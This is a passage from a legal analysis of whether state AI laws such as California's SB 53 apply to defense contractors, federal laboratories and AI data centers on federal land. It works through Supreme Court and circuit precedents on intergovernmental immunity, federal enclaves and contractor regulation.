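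Rubenstein cites *Goodyear* as an example of a state applying its law to a federal contractor. The Court did allow this, but only because of the 1936 statute. Where no such statute exists, the decision favors the operator of a federal plant, and no statute authorizes states to apply their AI laws to federal laboratories.

Like the Portsmouth plant, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons, is federally owned and privately managed. If its computers were large enough to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the laboratory's operator would appear to be a frontier developer under SB 53. It is less clear whether the operator would be a large frontier developer. The Energy Department reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a fee. A laboratory of Livermore's size has costs far above the $500 million revenue threshold, but the fee is much smaller,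 and SB 53 does not specify how to treat reimbursements when calculating revenue.

*Goodyear* would probably prevent California from enforcing most of these duties against the operator. The state might reply that SB 53 sets no safety standard and requires no permit. Miller's side made a similar argument in *Goodyear*, that *Hancock* protected federal plants only from rules that could shut them down. The Court saw no important difference between requiring a permit and ordering compliance, because either way the state claims authority over how the federal function is carried out. An attorney general who sought a penalty because Livermore had departed from its framework would be claiming the same authority.

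The whistleblower section is a closer case. An employee's retaliation suit may force the operator to pay damages or restore a job, but the state does not supervise the operator's research. Such a suit is nearer to the extra award in Miller, and the Court left open whether that kind of indirect pressure is regulation. An employee of the operator could plausibly argue that the section applies, but the 1936 statute would not support the argument because a retaliation claim is not workers' compensation.

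The protection covers the federal facility and its work, but not the companies' activities elsewhere. A firm that helps manage Livermore and also trains a commercial model in its own data center would have the usual state-law duties for that model. It is less certain whether the protection would apply if a laboratory let an AI company train a commercial product on a government supercomputer. The machine would still be federal property, but the company could not easily show that its product was a federal function.

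### Federal enclaves

The status of the land can also affect whether state law applies. Article I, section 8, clause 17 of the Constitution gives Congress exclusive legislative power over places it buys with the consent of the state legislature for forts, arsenals and "other needful Buildings". These places, known as federal enclaves, include many older military bases.

Federally owned land becomes an enclave only if the state has given up its jurisdiction, and many states kept some powers when they did so. Since 1940, a federal statute has also required a federal official to accept jurisdiction formally. Without that acceptance, courts presume that the state still governs. Two federal sites in the same county, or two parcels on the same base, can therefore have different legal status.

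When land becomes a federal enclave, the state laws then in force generally survive as federal law until Congress replaces them, unless they interfere with federal purposes. Later state laws do not apply unless Congress allows them. In *Paul v. United States* (1963), military bases in California were buying milk for less than the state's minimum wholesale prices. The Supreme Court held that those prices could not apply to milk the bases bought with money appropriated by Congress, because federal procurement rules required competitive buying.

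The bases also bought milk with other money, such as income from their shops and clubs. Whether California's milk prices applied to those purchases depended on state law when the government acquired the land. If the state already controlled milk prices then and had kept the same basic scheme, its current prices could apply despite many revisions since. The Court sent the case back for a judge to determine whether that was so.

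SB 53 should not apply inside existing federal enclaves, because it took effect in January 2026, long after the government acquired them, and does not continue any earlier scheme of AI regulation. If the government created a new enclave in California now, SB 53 would probably apply there as federal law, but a substantially different AI law passed later would not. California's older general whistleblower statute might apply on some bases and not on others, depending on when the government acquired each one.

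The enclave rule is broader than *Goodyear* in one respect, because it protects private companies whatever they do in the enclave. But it mainly protects conduct that takes place there. In 1943 the Supreme Court stopped California from punishing a dairy for selling cheap milk to the Army at Moffett Field, an enclave, even though the dairy did business throughout the state. By the same reasoning, California could not penalize an AI company for breaking its framework during a training run on enclave land. The company would still have to publish a framework and report incidents through its San Francisco office, because those duties cover its whole business.

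Congress has allowed some state laws to apply on federal enclaves. Besides the 1936 statute on workers' compensation, an earlier one lets people recover damages under state law for injuries and deaths there. If an AI system killed someone on a base, the family could sue in many cases, even if the developer did not have to report the incident to the state.

### AI data centers on federal land

The rules on federal land are becoming more relevant because the government is offering its own land for commercial AI. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 candidate sites for data centers, and it later moved ahead with four of them with private developers. Projects are now planned at the two uranium plants from *Hancock* and *Goodyear*.

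The Paducah project is the most detailed. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into AI data* (2026) reported in July that the department had chosen the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a $100 billion complex on the site. NextEra Energy will build gas-fired generation and battery storage for the 1.8-gigawatt data center campus, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031. Brookfield was still discussing the use of the space with commercial partners. The department had announced a similar project at Portsmouth in March.

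The plan for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which once made nuclear weapons materials, is a phased lease. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate for a 1-gigawatt data center with its own power supply. The agency stressed that the selection was not a final lease.

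The military is also offering land for data centers. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* evaluated 12 sites that the Department of War had offered for lease and 17 Energy Department sites. It found that nearly all of them lacked enough existing generation to power a gigawatt-scale center, so large projects at most of these sites are probably years away. The military normally leases spare land under a statute that lets states tax the tenant's interest, another case in which Congress has consented to a specific kind of state power.

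These projects have a weaker claim to immunity than the plants they replace. In 1980, Goodyear made Navy fuel at Portsmouth under the Energy Department's supervision, whereas the new developers would run data centers for commercial customers. *Goodyear* relied on a specific federal mission and on federal control of the contractor. The administration describes winning the AI race as a national security priority, and a tenant could cite that as a federal purpose, but a general policy goal provides neither the specific mission nor the control.

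The enclave rule may not help the tenants either. In *Goodyear*, the Court treated Portsmouth as a federal facility that was not an enclave. The government assembled the Paducah and Savannah River sites after 1940, so each would be an enclave only if a federal official formally accepted jurisdiction. Any such acceptance would appear in the land records. At Paducah, state utility regulators must approve a power agreement, a modest sign that the parties expect Kentucky law to apply to at least part of the project.

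None of these sites is in California, New York or Illinois, so their legal status matters even less for the state AI laws. A company that trained its model at Paducah and offered it to customers in New York would come under the RAISE Act because it deployed the model in New York. If its headquarters were in California, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53 wherever it trained the model.

A base in California would raise the issue more directly. An AI company that leased enclave land there could argue that SB 53 does not govern its conduct during training on the site, and a term in its lease might also trigger the contract-conflict clause in section 5(d). That clause would not help a company that rented computing capacity from a developer such as Brookfield, which is not a federal entity. The agency that owns the land could remove much of the doubt with a lease term requiring tenants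 to follow state AI law.

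## The argument that federal supremacy shields defense contractors

A company that trains a military model in its own data center cannot rely on the rules that protect federal facilities and federal land. To escape state law, it would have to argue that the Supremacy Clause protects federal work no matter where it happens or who does it. Companies that run immigration detention centers have taken this argument furthest, in lawsuits against states that oppose their business.

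The clearest version of this argument is in the GEO Group's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026), filed at the U.S. Supreme Court in April. GEO accepts that states may apply some laws to federal contractors, but argues that they may not directly regulate how a contractor performs a "distinctly federal function". It reads *Goodyear* as protecting the federal function itself, whoever carries it out. In a complaint against New Jersey, GEO claimed more broadly that a contractor "enjoys and is clothed in" the federal government's immunity, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Murphy*.

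The Justice Department, which now has a task force to challenge state AI laws, supports the narrower claim. GEO quotes the department's argument that applying Washington State's minimum wage to immigration detainees "disrupts a national program", and says three successive administrations have supported its position. But the department does not accept that contractors simply inherit the government's immunity. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Rejects Contractor Immunity in Decade-Old Detention Fight* (2025), the department told the Supreme Court that contractors who followed federal instructions may have a defense to liability but have no right to avoid a trial. The Court ruled against GEO in that case in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*.

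In *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824), a case about a bank, Chief Justice Marshall considered a hypothetical contractor that supplied provisions to a military post. He thought a state could tax the contractor's property like anyone else's, but could not control the purchase or delivery of the provisions. Later courts have kept his distinction between state laws that raise the cost of federal work and state laws that control it.

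### Licensing a contractor the government has chosen

In May 1954 a construction company called Leslie Miller bid to build facilities at an Air Force base in Arkansas. The government accepted the bid, and work began in June. In September the state charged the company with working without a license from its contractor licensing board, and an Arkansas court convicted it of bidding, signing the contract and starting work without one. The federal government had not taken jurisdiction over the land, so the company could not argue that the base was a federal enclave.

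In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a federal contractor's conviction for working without a state license. Federal procurement law told officials to choose a "responsible" bidder, and federal regulations listed the factors to consider. Arkansas's licensing board used similar factors. The Court reasoned that the license requirement would give the board "a virtual power of review" over a decision that Congress had assigned to federal officials. It relied on *Johnson v. Maryland*, which involved a government mail-truck driver, although Leslie Miller was a private company.

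SB 53 does not require a company to get a license or prove its competence to a California official before it trains and delivers a military model, and the law's main sanction is a civil penalty. *Leslie Miller* therefore gives a contractor little help against SB 53 as it stands. The case would matter much more if California adopted the shutdown power that Governor Newsom has proposed and used it to stop a model that the Department of War had chosen.

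The disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require are closer to the Arkansas license. A company that trained frontier models only for the military could argue that neither state may stop federal work over a missing statement. The states could answer that they do not use the statement to judge whether the company is fit for the job. The dispute would hardly matter for a developer that also sells to the public, since it would have to file for its commercial business anyway.

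### Approving the price of military shipments

*Public Utilities Commission of California v. United States* (1958) concerned the rates for moving government property. Federal law allowed procurement officials to negotiate these rates with transport companies, but California required the companies to get its utility commission's approval before giving the government a reduced rate.

The Supreme Court held that California could not apply this requirement to the government's shipments. Federal officials had discretion to negotiate, but state law let them exercise it "only if the Commission approves". The requirement fell on the transport companies, but the Court treated it as a prohibition on the federal government. The ruling helps defense contractors because it means a state cannot always avoid the Supremacy Clause by addressing its law to a private company.

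The Court also noted that waiting for approval would delay shipments and could disrupt the military missions that depended on them. A military officer testified that if every state required approval, the government would sink into an "administrative morass" and "never win the war".

An AI company could make a similar complaint about SB 53's transparency reports. If delivery to the Department of War counts as deployment, the company must publish its report by the time it delivers the model, so California would be putting a condition on when the military can receive it. But no state official reviews the report before delivery, and the company controls how quickly it writes one. SB 53 also leaves the price and other terms of the sale to the parties.

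The justices also said their decision did not address cases in which a state imposes safety or other requirements on a federal contractor and no federal regulation conflicts with them. Most of SB 53 fits that description.

### Banning private immigration detention

In 2019 California passed Assembly Bill 32, which banned private detention facilities. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains immigrants facing deportation, relied on private centers for almost all its capacity in the state. Its agreements with local governments provided only 220 beds in active use, and another California law stopped those governments from expanding the agreements. GEO Group, a private prison company, and the federal government sued.

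In *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled eight to three against California. The majority included judges appointed by presidents of both parties, according to Daily Journal's *State ban on private prisons violates Supremacy Clause, Circuit rules* (2022). Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Congress had given federal officials discretion over where to hold detainees, and that California was overriding their decision to use contractors. If a state could not require a federal contractor to get a license, as *Leslie Miller* held, it could hardly ban every contractor in the field. The court found GEO and the government likely to win and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the other requirements for an injunction.

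California had argued that a law regulating only private companies could never violate intergovernmental immunity. The Supreme Court split four to four on a similar question in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a dispute over liquor sales to military bases. Four justices thought immunity covered only direct regulation and discrimination, and that Congress could protect contractors further by preempting state law. The other four thought immunity also covered neutral laws that substantially interfere with a federal program. The Ninth Circuit concluded that a state law controlling federal operations could violate immunity even if it applied only to contractors, but it declined to adopt an exact test.

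Chief Judge Mary Murguia, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit, agreed that the ban substantially interfered with important federal operations, but thought the Supreme Court had limited immunity to state laws that regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it. In her view, only preemption could have defeated the ban, and Congress had not spoken clearly enough to preempt it.

The ruling also weakens the broadest claim for contractors. The Ninth Circuit majority described their protection as "substantially narrower" than a federal employee's and withdrew an earlier decision's statement that immunity treats contractors the same as the government. A company therefore cannot defeat SB 53 in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, just by showing that the state could not impose the law on the Department of War.

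SB 53 also does not override a federal choice the way the detention ban did. The Department of War may buy from any frontier developer, even one that has not met its state duties. The Ninth Circuit had earlier let California inspect immigration detention centers, and the majority in the detention-ban case distinguished that decision because inspections did not control whether or where ICE could hold people. If a state may send inspectors into a facility doing federal work, it can probably ask a contractor for a safety report, at least when the report contains nothing secret.

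The New Jersey case concerned a similar ban. CoreCivic had run a detention center in Elizabeth under federal contracts since 1996 and planned to renew its contract in 2023, but a 2021 state law forbade the renewal. Federal officials called the center "mission critical" because it was near two international airports. Without it, they said, officers would have to drive detainees more than 250 miles to central Pennsylvania.

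In *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), the Third Circuit struck down the law as applied to CoreCivic by two votes to one. Judge Stephanos Bibas, a Trump appointee, wrote the opinion, and Judge Cheryl Ann Krause, an Obama appointee, joined it (The Washington Times, 2025). Bibas went further than the Ninth Circuit by calling the ban a direct regulation of the federal government. The ban covered only sellers of detention services, but the federal government was the only buyer, so banning the sale had the same effect as forbidding the government to buy.

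He gave a second reason, which could apply to laws other than bans. He wrote that a state also regulates the government directly when it substantially interferes with a core federal function, and he cited the evidence about the airports and the long drive. To use this reasoning against SB 53, a contractor or the Department of War would need comparable evidence, for example that a supplier refused a military order because of duties the state imposed, or that a framework requirement delayed a delivery for months.

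At oral argument New Jersey conceded that, on its theory, all fifty states could ban contractors from building weapons for the military. Bibas replied that such bans would "cripple national defense". His argument is persuasive, and it would defeat a state law that prohibited companies from supplying AI to the Department of War. It is much weaker against a law that requires a supplier to publish its safety practices. Unlike immigration detention, a frontier model usually has many buyers, and SB 53 does not stop its developer from selling to any of them.

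The Third Circuit called its holding narrow. It covered only a ban on contracts in a market where the federal government is the sole buyer of services that carry out a core federal power. The majority left open how immunity applies to neutral conditions on contracts, and most of SB 53 can fairly be described that way.

Judge Thomas Ambro dissented from the Third Circuit ruling because he thought judges had no reliable way to separate a burden from a ban. He noted that the federal government's own lawyer could not say at argument where a state law crosses the line. If Congress wanted ICE to keep using private centers, he wrote, it could pass a law saying so. Rubenstein agrees with the dissenters and objects that the majority relied partly on New Jersey's motive for passing the law. In his view, the Supreme Court considers how a state law treats the federal government, not why legislators wrote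 it.

### Rules on how contractors do federal work

The detention cases are hard for a contractor to rely on, because SB 53 bans nothing. A better precedent is *Boeing Co. v. Movassaghi* (2014), in which the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law that set cleanup standards for a former rocket and nuclear research site near Los Angeles. The Department of Energy was responsible for the radioactive contamination there and had hired Boeing to clean it up. California's standards were stricter than the federal ones, so they would have changed how Boeing did the cleanup.

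Both detention rulings cite *Boeing* with approval. The Ninth Circuit used it to distinguish taxes, which make federal work more expensive, from laws that control what contractors must do under their contracts or how they do it. Under that test, a state might violate the Supremacy Clause by prescribing how a contractor performs a contract, even if it doesn't ban the contract.

Federal supremacy is the strongest argument against the duty to follow a frontier AI framework. Suppose the Department of War hires a company to adapt a model for planning air operations. The company's framework promises a month of testing for dangerous cyber capabilities after any major change, but the company delivers the model after a week. If the California attorney general sought a penalty, the company could argue that the state was dictating how it performed a federal contract, as California had tried to do to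 Boeing.

California would have a good answer, because the company wrote the promise itself, whereas in *Boeing* the state chose the cleanup standard. SB 53 sets no testing period, and a company could write separate procedures for military work as long as its framework still met the statute. A judge might still find that the penalty controls federal work, especially if the Department of War had asked for early delivery. The contractor's argument is weaker against incident reports, which a company files after the event, and weakest against publication requirements for its commercial models.

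### The constitutional assignment of defense

Defense contractors can argue more strongly than the detention companies could that their work serves a core federal function. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy, and makes the President commander in chief. It also bars the states from keeping troops or warships in peacetime without Congress's consent, and from fighting a war unless an enemy has invaded or is about to. It has no comparable list of clauses on immigration. If detaining immigrants is a core federal function, the use of military force must be one too.

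States can regulate some military suppliers even though they have no power over war. In 1943, during World War II, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk prices against a dairy that supplied an Army camp. The government had to pay more, but the state had not tried to run the camp. A contractor therefore needs to show that a state law interferes with how the government defends the country, not just that its customer is the military.

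The best support for applying this argument to a disclosure law is a foreign-policy case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). In 1999 California required insurers doing business there to disclose information about policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid benefits. Meanwhile, the President had made agreements with European governments that favored voluntary settlements. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the California law was invalid because it interfered with the President's policy.

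*Garamendi* shows that California can't defend SB 53 merely by arguing that the law only requires disclosure. If the President had an established policy, backed by his constitutional powers, of keeping the capabilities of a class of military AI models secret, a state duty to publish them could be preempted for the same reason. But the Court relied on a specific conflict with an existing policy, and a general wish for American leadership in AI would be a much weaker basis for preemption. Companies' right to redact would also remove many of the likely conflicts.

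### Discrimination against federal contractors

The other branch of intergovernmental immunity bars states from treating the federal government or its contractors worse than others. *United States v. Washington* (2022) concerned Hanford, a former site in Washington State for making nuclear weapons plutonium, where the federal government now runs a vast cleanup. Private contractors employ most of the workers. In 2018 the state made it easier for Hanford workers to claim compensation by presuming that their work caused certain illnesses, unless clear and convincing evidence showed otherwise.

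The law covered only people who worked directly or indirectly for the federal government, which bore the extra cost. State employees at Hanford and workers at private companies elsewhere had to prove their claims under the ordinary rules.

A unanimous Supreme Court struck down the law. The state relied on the 1936 workers' compensation statute at issue in *Goodyear*. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Congress had allowed states to extend their general laws to federal sites, but had not clearly allowed them to write worse rules for federal contractors.

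A state burden that discriminates against federal work can be invalid even if it is small. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of California's inspections of immigration detention centers but rejected one requirement, a review of how detainees had been arrested and transferred. The state imposed that review only on immigration detention, and the court refused to excuse the discrimination on the ground that the burden was small.

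SB 53's duties depend on a company's computing power and revenue, not on whether it has defense contracts. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would have the same duties if they canceled their military contracts. Defense software firms that have never trained a frontier model have no duties under the act, however much they sell to the Pentagon. Rubenstein describes the test as whether a state treats federal contractors worse than comparable commercial firms. SB 53 treats them slightly better, through its federal-activity exclusion and contract-conflict clause.

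A company could try arguing from the law's practical effect, since the law covers only a handful of companies, several of which supply the military. GEO makes this kind of argument about its detention center in Tacoma, Washington. The state's minimum-wage law applies to private employers generally but exempts state and local prisons and jails, so in practice GEO's center is the only detention facility that must pay detainees the minimum wage.

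The comparison fails for SB 53 because GEO's argument depends on the state exempting its own facilities that do the same work. California has not exempted any equivalent group of state-run AI developers. The companies SB 53 covers also do most of their business with private customers, so the burden doesn't fall only on federal work. When the Supreme Court upheld a California county tax on federal employees' housing in 1977, it observed that there is a political check against abuse when a tax also falls on a state's own voters. Large AI companies with headquarters and thousands of employees in California have some of the same protection.

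New York is a little more exposed because it exempts the state-backed Empire AI consortium and universities that do academic AI research. If a contractor running a federal research program trained a frontier model in New York for the same kind of research, it would face duties that the state's own consortium does not. The contractor could compare this to the 1989 pension case that Michigan lost. New York would have to show a significant difference between the two projects. It could point to any commercial or military use of the contractor's model, but a purely academic program would be harder to distinguish.

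A future amendment could easily give contractors a stronger claim. If California required extra reports about models sold to the Department of War, or charged higher penalties for failures in military versions, it would repeat Washington's mistake at Hanford. Legislators who want more information about military AI would be safer asking every developer about every major customer.

### The cases pending at the Supreme Court

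The Supreme Court has not decided whether states may ban private immigration detention, but GEO has asked it in two petitions to clarify how far immunity protects contractors. In the first, a minimum-wage case from Tacoma, GEO wants to overturn a $23.2 million verdict for detainees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Seek Government View in GEO Detainee $1-a-Day Pay Case* (2026). The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Ugochukwu Nwauzor* (2026) shows that the justices asked for the federal government's views in May and that the Solicitor General filed its brief on September 15. The Court scheduled the petition for its private conference on November 6, then rescheduled it for November 13 without ruling.

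GEO filed the second petition, *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Bob Ferguson* (2026), with the U.S. Supreme Court in July. It challenges an August 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about Washington's rules for conditions at the same center. GEO says the rules cover matters such as special diets, free phone calls and housekeeping. This case is closer to the dispute over AI frameworks because the state is regulating how a contractor does federal work without forbidding the work.

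Lower courts disagree on how to treat such laws. According to GEO, the Second, Third and Fourth Circuits give contractors the government's own protection when they perform distinctly federal functions. In 1985 the Second Circuit, which includes New York, stopped a Connecticut town from requiring federal contractors to get building permits because the effect was the same as requiring the government to get them. New York's RAISE Act could therefore face a harder test than SB 53. The Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, took a narrower view of direct regulation in 2022, when it upheld a state law that barred local governments from holding immigration detainees. However, that law regulated only the state's own institutions.

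GEO had a setback in April 2026, when the Supreme Court repeated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, a suit against a military contractor, that companies do not perform governmental functions merely because they supply the government. GEO responds that some contractors do perform such functions, and that detaining people for the federal government is a clear example.

If the justices accepted that position, courts would ask whether California could impose SB 53 on the Department of War if the department did the same work itself. California could not, so the dispute would be about which work is distinctly federal. Training a general-purpose model is an ordinary commercial activity, even when the military pays for it. A company whose own staff operated a targeting system for the department would have a much better claim, but only for that operation.

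## The argument that states may regulate defense contractors like other companies

The argument for state power is that defense contractors are private companies, and having a federal customer doesn't exempt them from state rules on things like wages, buildings and advertising. Rubenstein, who made the fullest recent version of this argument in July 2026, wrote that a federal contract rarely makes a company part of the government, so the ban on states directly regulating the federal government usually doesn't protect it. A contractor can still invoke the ban on states discriminating against the federal government or its contractors, but SB 53 does not single out companies for their military work.

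On Rubenstein's reasoning, California can enforce the act against a military supplier for the same reason it can enforce its fraud laws. But he thinks federal law may still displace a neutral state law that overrides a federal contracting decision or punishes a company for something the government specifically told it to do.

Rubenstein extends the argument to companies that have no federal contract but sell into the same market. His main example is data brokers, whose location records sometimes end up with federal agencies. A state may make brokers register and obtain people's consent, although a law aimed only at sales to federal buyers would be harder to defend. A developer that licenses its model to a defense company, which then sells a finished system to the Department of War, is in a similar position because the developer has no federal contract on which to base a claim of immunity.

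In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein argues that states may regulate AI until Congress passes a law that overrides theirs.

### Reports and labels for military liquor

The closest Supreme Court precedent is a dispute over liquor sold on military bases. The Department of Defense ran clubs and liquor stores at two Air Force bases in North Dakota, Grand Forks and Minot, and spent the income on recreation for service members. In 1986 Congress dropped a requirement that bases buy spirits in their home state and told the military to use "the most competitive source". The department then began buying in bulk from national distributors.

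Everyone else in North Dakota bought liquor through a state-controlled chain, in which distillers sold to licensed wholesalers, who sold to licensed retailers, and the state collected taxes along the way. The bases could skip the wholesalers, so their liquor was cheaper, and the state feared that it would end up in the civilian market. Officials in Washington State had reported purchases at military stores there so large that each customer would have had to drink 85 cases in a year.

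North Dakota had two rules to prevent this. Since 1978, anyone bringing liquor into the state had to report the amount each month. From 1986, out-of-state distillers that sold directly to a base also had to label every bottle as being for consumption only on the base. The state sold the labels for three to five cents each. The federal government sued after five distillers and importers refused to ship to the bases under these rules and a sixth raised its prices by up to $20.50 a case.

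In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the state's reporting rule unanimously and its labeling rule by five votes to four.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, emphasized that both rules applied to suppliers and left the military free to buy from anyone. Highway taxes, safety rules and minimum wages also make military supplies more expensive, and the Court had long since stopped treating such added costs as unconstitutional. In his view, a neutral law regulating suppliers did not violate intergovernmental immunity. Any further protection for suppliers had to come from Congress, and the 1986 statute did not mention labels or reports.

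The labels looked discriminatory because they applied only to liquor bound for federal bases. Stevens answered that judges should consider the state's whole system. Every other retailer in North Dakota had to buy from a licensed wholesaler, while the military could buy from either a wholesaler or an out-of-state distiller, so the state was treating the military better than other retailers.

Justice Antonin Scalia cast the fifth vote to uphold the label rule, but on narrower grounds. The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, forbids bringing liquor into a state in violation of its laws. Scalia read it to mean that North Dakota could have required even the federal government to buy from wholesalers in the state, so the state could also let the government buy elsewhere if the bottles were labeled. Without the amendment, he would not have let the state force the military to choose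 between a discriminatory label and a local supplier.

Justice William Brennan and three other justices would have struck down the labeling rule. They thought immunity also protected contractors from neutral laws that "actually and substantially" interfere with a federal program. Brennan wrote that the labels cost far more than five cents a bottle, because a distiller had to separate the bottles for two bases from the rest of its stock and track them through production and shipping. The five companies that withdrew were the main US distributors of nine popular brands, including Jim Beam and Smirnoff. Brennan added that the difficulties would multiply if other states copied the rule.

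Brennan's group nevertheless accepted the reporting rule. It applied to everyone who sent liquor into North Dakota, so a distiller filed the same paperwork whether it sold to an air base or a private wholesaler. The rule was eight years old when the suppliers withdrew, and the government had no evidence that it had caused anyone to raise prices or stop selling.

### Applying the liquor rules to SB 53

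SB 53 resembles the reporting rule more than the labeling rule.

| | Reporting rule (upheld 9–0) | Labeling rule (upheld 5–4) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Anyone bringing liquor into the state | Out-of-state distillers selling directly to bases | Frontier developers, whoever their customers are |
| What they must do | Report amounts every month | Label each bottle | Publish a framework and reports; report incidents; follow the framework |
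| Effect on the product | None | Separate handling of military bottles | Mostly none, but the framework can affect testing and release |
| Evidence of harm to military buying | None | Five suppliers withdrew and one raised prices | A contractor would have to supply it |

The vote on the reports is the best precedent for SB 53's incident reports and its confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Even the justices with the broader view of immunity accepted neutral reporting requirements. The transparency reports are also neutral, because although adapting a model for the military may require a new report, a substantial adaptation for a bank or a hospital would require one too.

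The labels are a better comparison for a law that applied only to military sales, such as one requiring a register of models delivered to the Department of War. Scalia's reason for accepting the labels would not help the state, because no constitutional amendment gives it special power over AI. Under the reasoning in the 1990 opinions, Scalia and Brennan's group would probably have formed a majority against the register.

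The distillers could also avoid the labels by no longer selling to the bases, but a commercial AI company that turned down military work would still have to comply with SB 53, because it would need a framework for its other models and have to report incidents. The act therefore gives such a company little reason to refuse the Department of War, and a contractor would struggle to find evidence like the distillers' withdrawal. A company that trained a frontier model only for the military would have a stronger incentive to stop that work.

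The duty to follow a framework comes closest to the burden that worried Brennan. It can change how a company tests and when it delivers a model, much as the labels disrupted the distillers' production. But unlike the labels, the duty also applies to the company's commercial products.

Stevens's opinion on the scope of immunity did not bind later courts, because only four justices joined it. The Supreme Court has since used a similar two-part test. In its 2022 decision on compensation for Hanford workers, it said that the Supremacy Clause "generally" protects the federal government from state laws that regulate it directly or discriminate against it. The Court did not list substantial interference as a third ground, but the word "generally" leaves some room for one. The appeals courts that struck down bans on private immigration detention have relied on a similar ground.

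Stevens also gave a narrower reading of two cases that contractors often cite, the Arkansas licensing case and the California case on shipping rates. He said that in each, the state law conflicted with a specific federal procurement rule. Brennan objected that the earlier opinions had relied on immunity. If Stevens was right, a contractor can use either case against SB 53 only if SB 53 conflicts with a federal rule.

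### Laws that raise the military's costs

Stevens relied partly on a World War II case about milk prices. In 1940 the Army set up a camp on land belonging to Pennsylvania, which kept its authority over the site. The Army invited bids for milk in February 1941, and three days later the state's Milk Control Commission warned dairies that its minimum prices applied. Penn Dairies bid well below the minimum, won the contract and delivered the milk. The commission then refused to license the company for the following year.

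In *Penn Dairies, Inc. v. Milk Control Commission of Pennsylvania* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the state. Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that companies supplying goods or services to the government "do not perform governmental functions". The Army could buy milk from anyone at any price without penalty, and only the seller had broken state law. Congress had told the Army to seek competitive bids, but Stone found no sign that Congress wanted the lowest price at the expense of every state regulation. Congress itself had raised the cost of government contracts by requiring minimum wages and American-made materials.

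Stone also reasoned that Congress could override a state law the Court wrongly upheld, but a state could do nothing if the Court wrongly struck its law down. Judges should therefore be slow to protect contractors when Congress has not done so.

The dairy in *Penn Dairies* lost its license to do business because of a sale to the Army during a military buildup, a harsher penalty than those in SB 53, which are mainly fines. But SB 53 can affect more than price, so the case supports the act most clearly where the only burden is the cost of compliance.

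One justice, writing separately in *Penn Dairies*, thought that high standards of public health mattered more to a nation at war than cheap milk, because disease often harmed armies more than combat did. California could similarly argue for SB 53 that a military relying on a commercial model benefits if the developer has to write down how it prevents theft and loss of control. Rubenstein notes that federal officials sometimes welcome state oversight of their contractors because it reduces their own work.

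The government had also cited an Army regulation that told purchasing officers not to enforce state price laws. Stone replied that Congress had not given the Army power to set those laws aside. A dissent argued that the Army's regulations had the force of law and displaced the state's prices.

The dissent's position became more important after *Paul v. United States*, the 1963 case in which federal procurement rules displaced California's milk prices. Brennan read that decision as limiting *Penn Dairies* to cases where federal law tolerates state prices. By the same logic, SB 53 is safer while procurement rules do not cover how AI suppliers test and report on their models. A valid Department of War regulation on this could change the result.

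The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Pacific Coast Dairy, Inc. v. Department of Agriculture* (1943) on the same day as *Penn Dairies* and ruled for the dairy, which supplied Moffett Field. Both dairies supplied the federal government, but of the two sites only Moffett Field was a federal enclave.

### When a contractor counts as the government

A contractor could avoid these precedents by showing that it is, for legal purposes, part of the government. Few companies have had a better claim to that status than Sandia Corporation, which managed a federal nuclear laboratory in Albuquerque. It did only federal research, took no fee, and owned nothing but $1,000 in government bonds. The government owned whatever Sandia bought, and Sandia paid its bills from a bank account funded by the Treasury.

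New Mexico taxed the receipts and property use of Sandia and two companies that worked at Los Alamos. The federal government sued in 1975 to stop most of the taxes. Two years later, while the case was still in court, it amended its contracts with the companies to say that they were its agents for certain purposes.

In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the taxes. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a company shares the government's immunity from tax only when "the two cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities". Sandia bought goods in its own name and ran its own daily operations. Its parent company, Western Electric, gained technical knowledge and free licenses to many of Sandia's inventions. The government had hired private companies for their expertise, so it could not have them treated as federal agencies for tax purposes.

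The late change to the contracts made no difference. Blackmun did not want officials to be able to change the scope of a constitutional immunity by editing a few words in a contract, and said only Congress could extend it. In *Arizona Dept. of Revenue v. Blaze Constr. Co.* (1999), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a company that did federal work on Indian reservations.

A commercial AI developer has much weaker ties to the government than Sandia did. It usually owns its model weights, works from its own offices and sells the same underlying model to the public. If Sandia was a separate entity, so are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A clause calling one of them a federal agent would not create a constitutional immunity. A contract term can sometimes exempt a company from SB 53, but only because the California Legislature chose to include section 5(d).

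*New Mexico* is less decisive about federal laboratories because it concerned taxes, and *Goodyear* later confirmed that contractor-run federal plants are protected from direct state regulation. The operator of such a plant may therefore have to pay a state's taxes without having to follow its safety rules.

Blackmun also noted that a state tax on contractors would be invalid if it substantially interfered with federal activities. Brennan relied on that remark in the liquor case and argued that regulations can interfere in many more ways than taxes can. A tax takes money from a contractor, but a testing rule may affect when the military receives a model.

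### Wages, notices and inspections at the federal government's contractors

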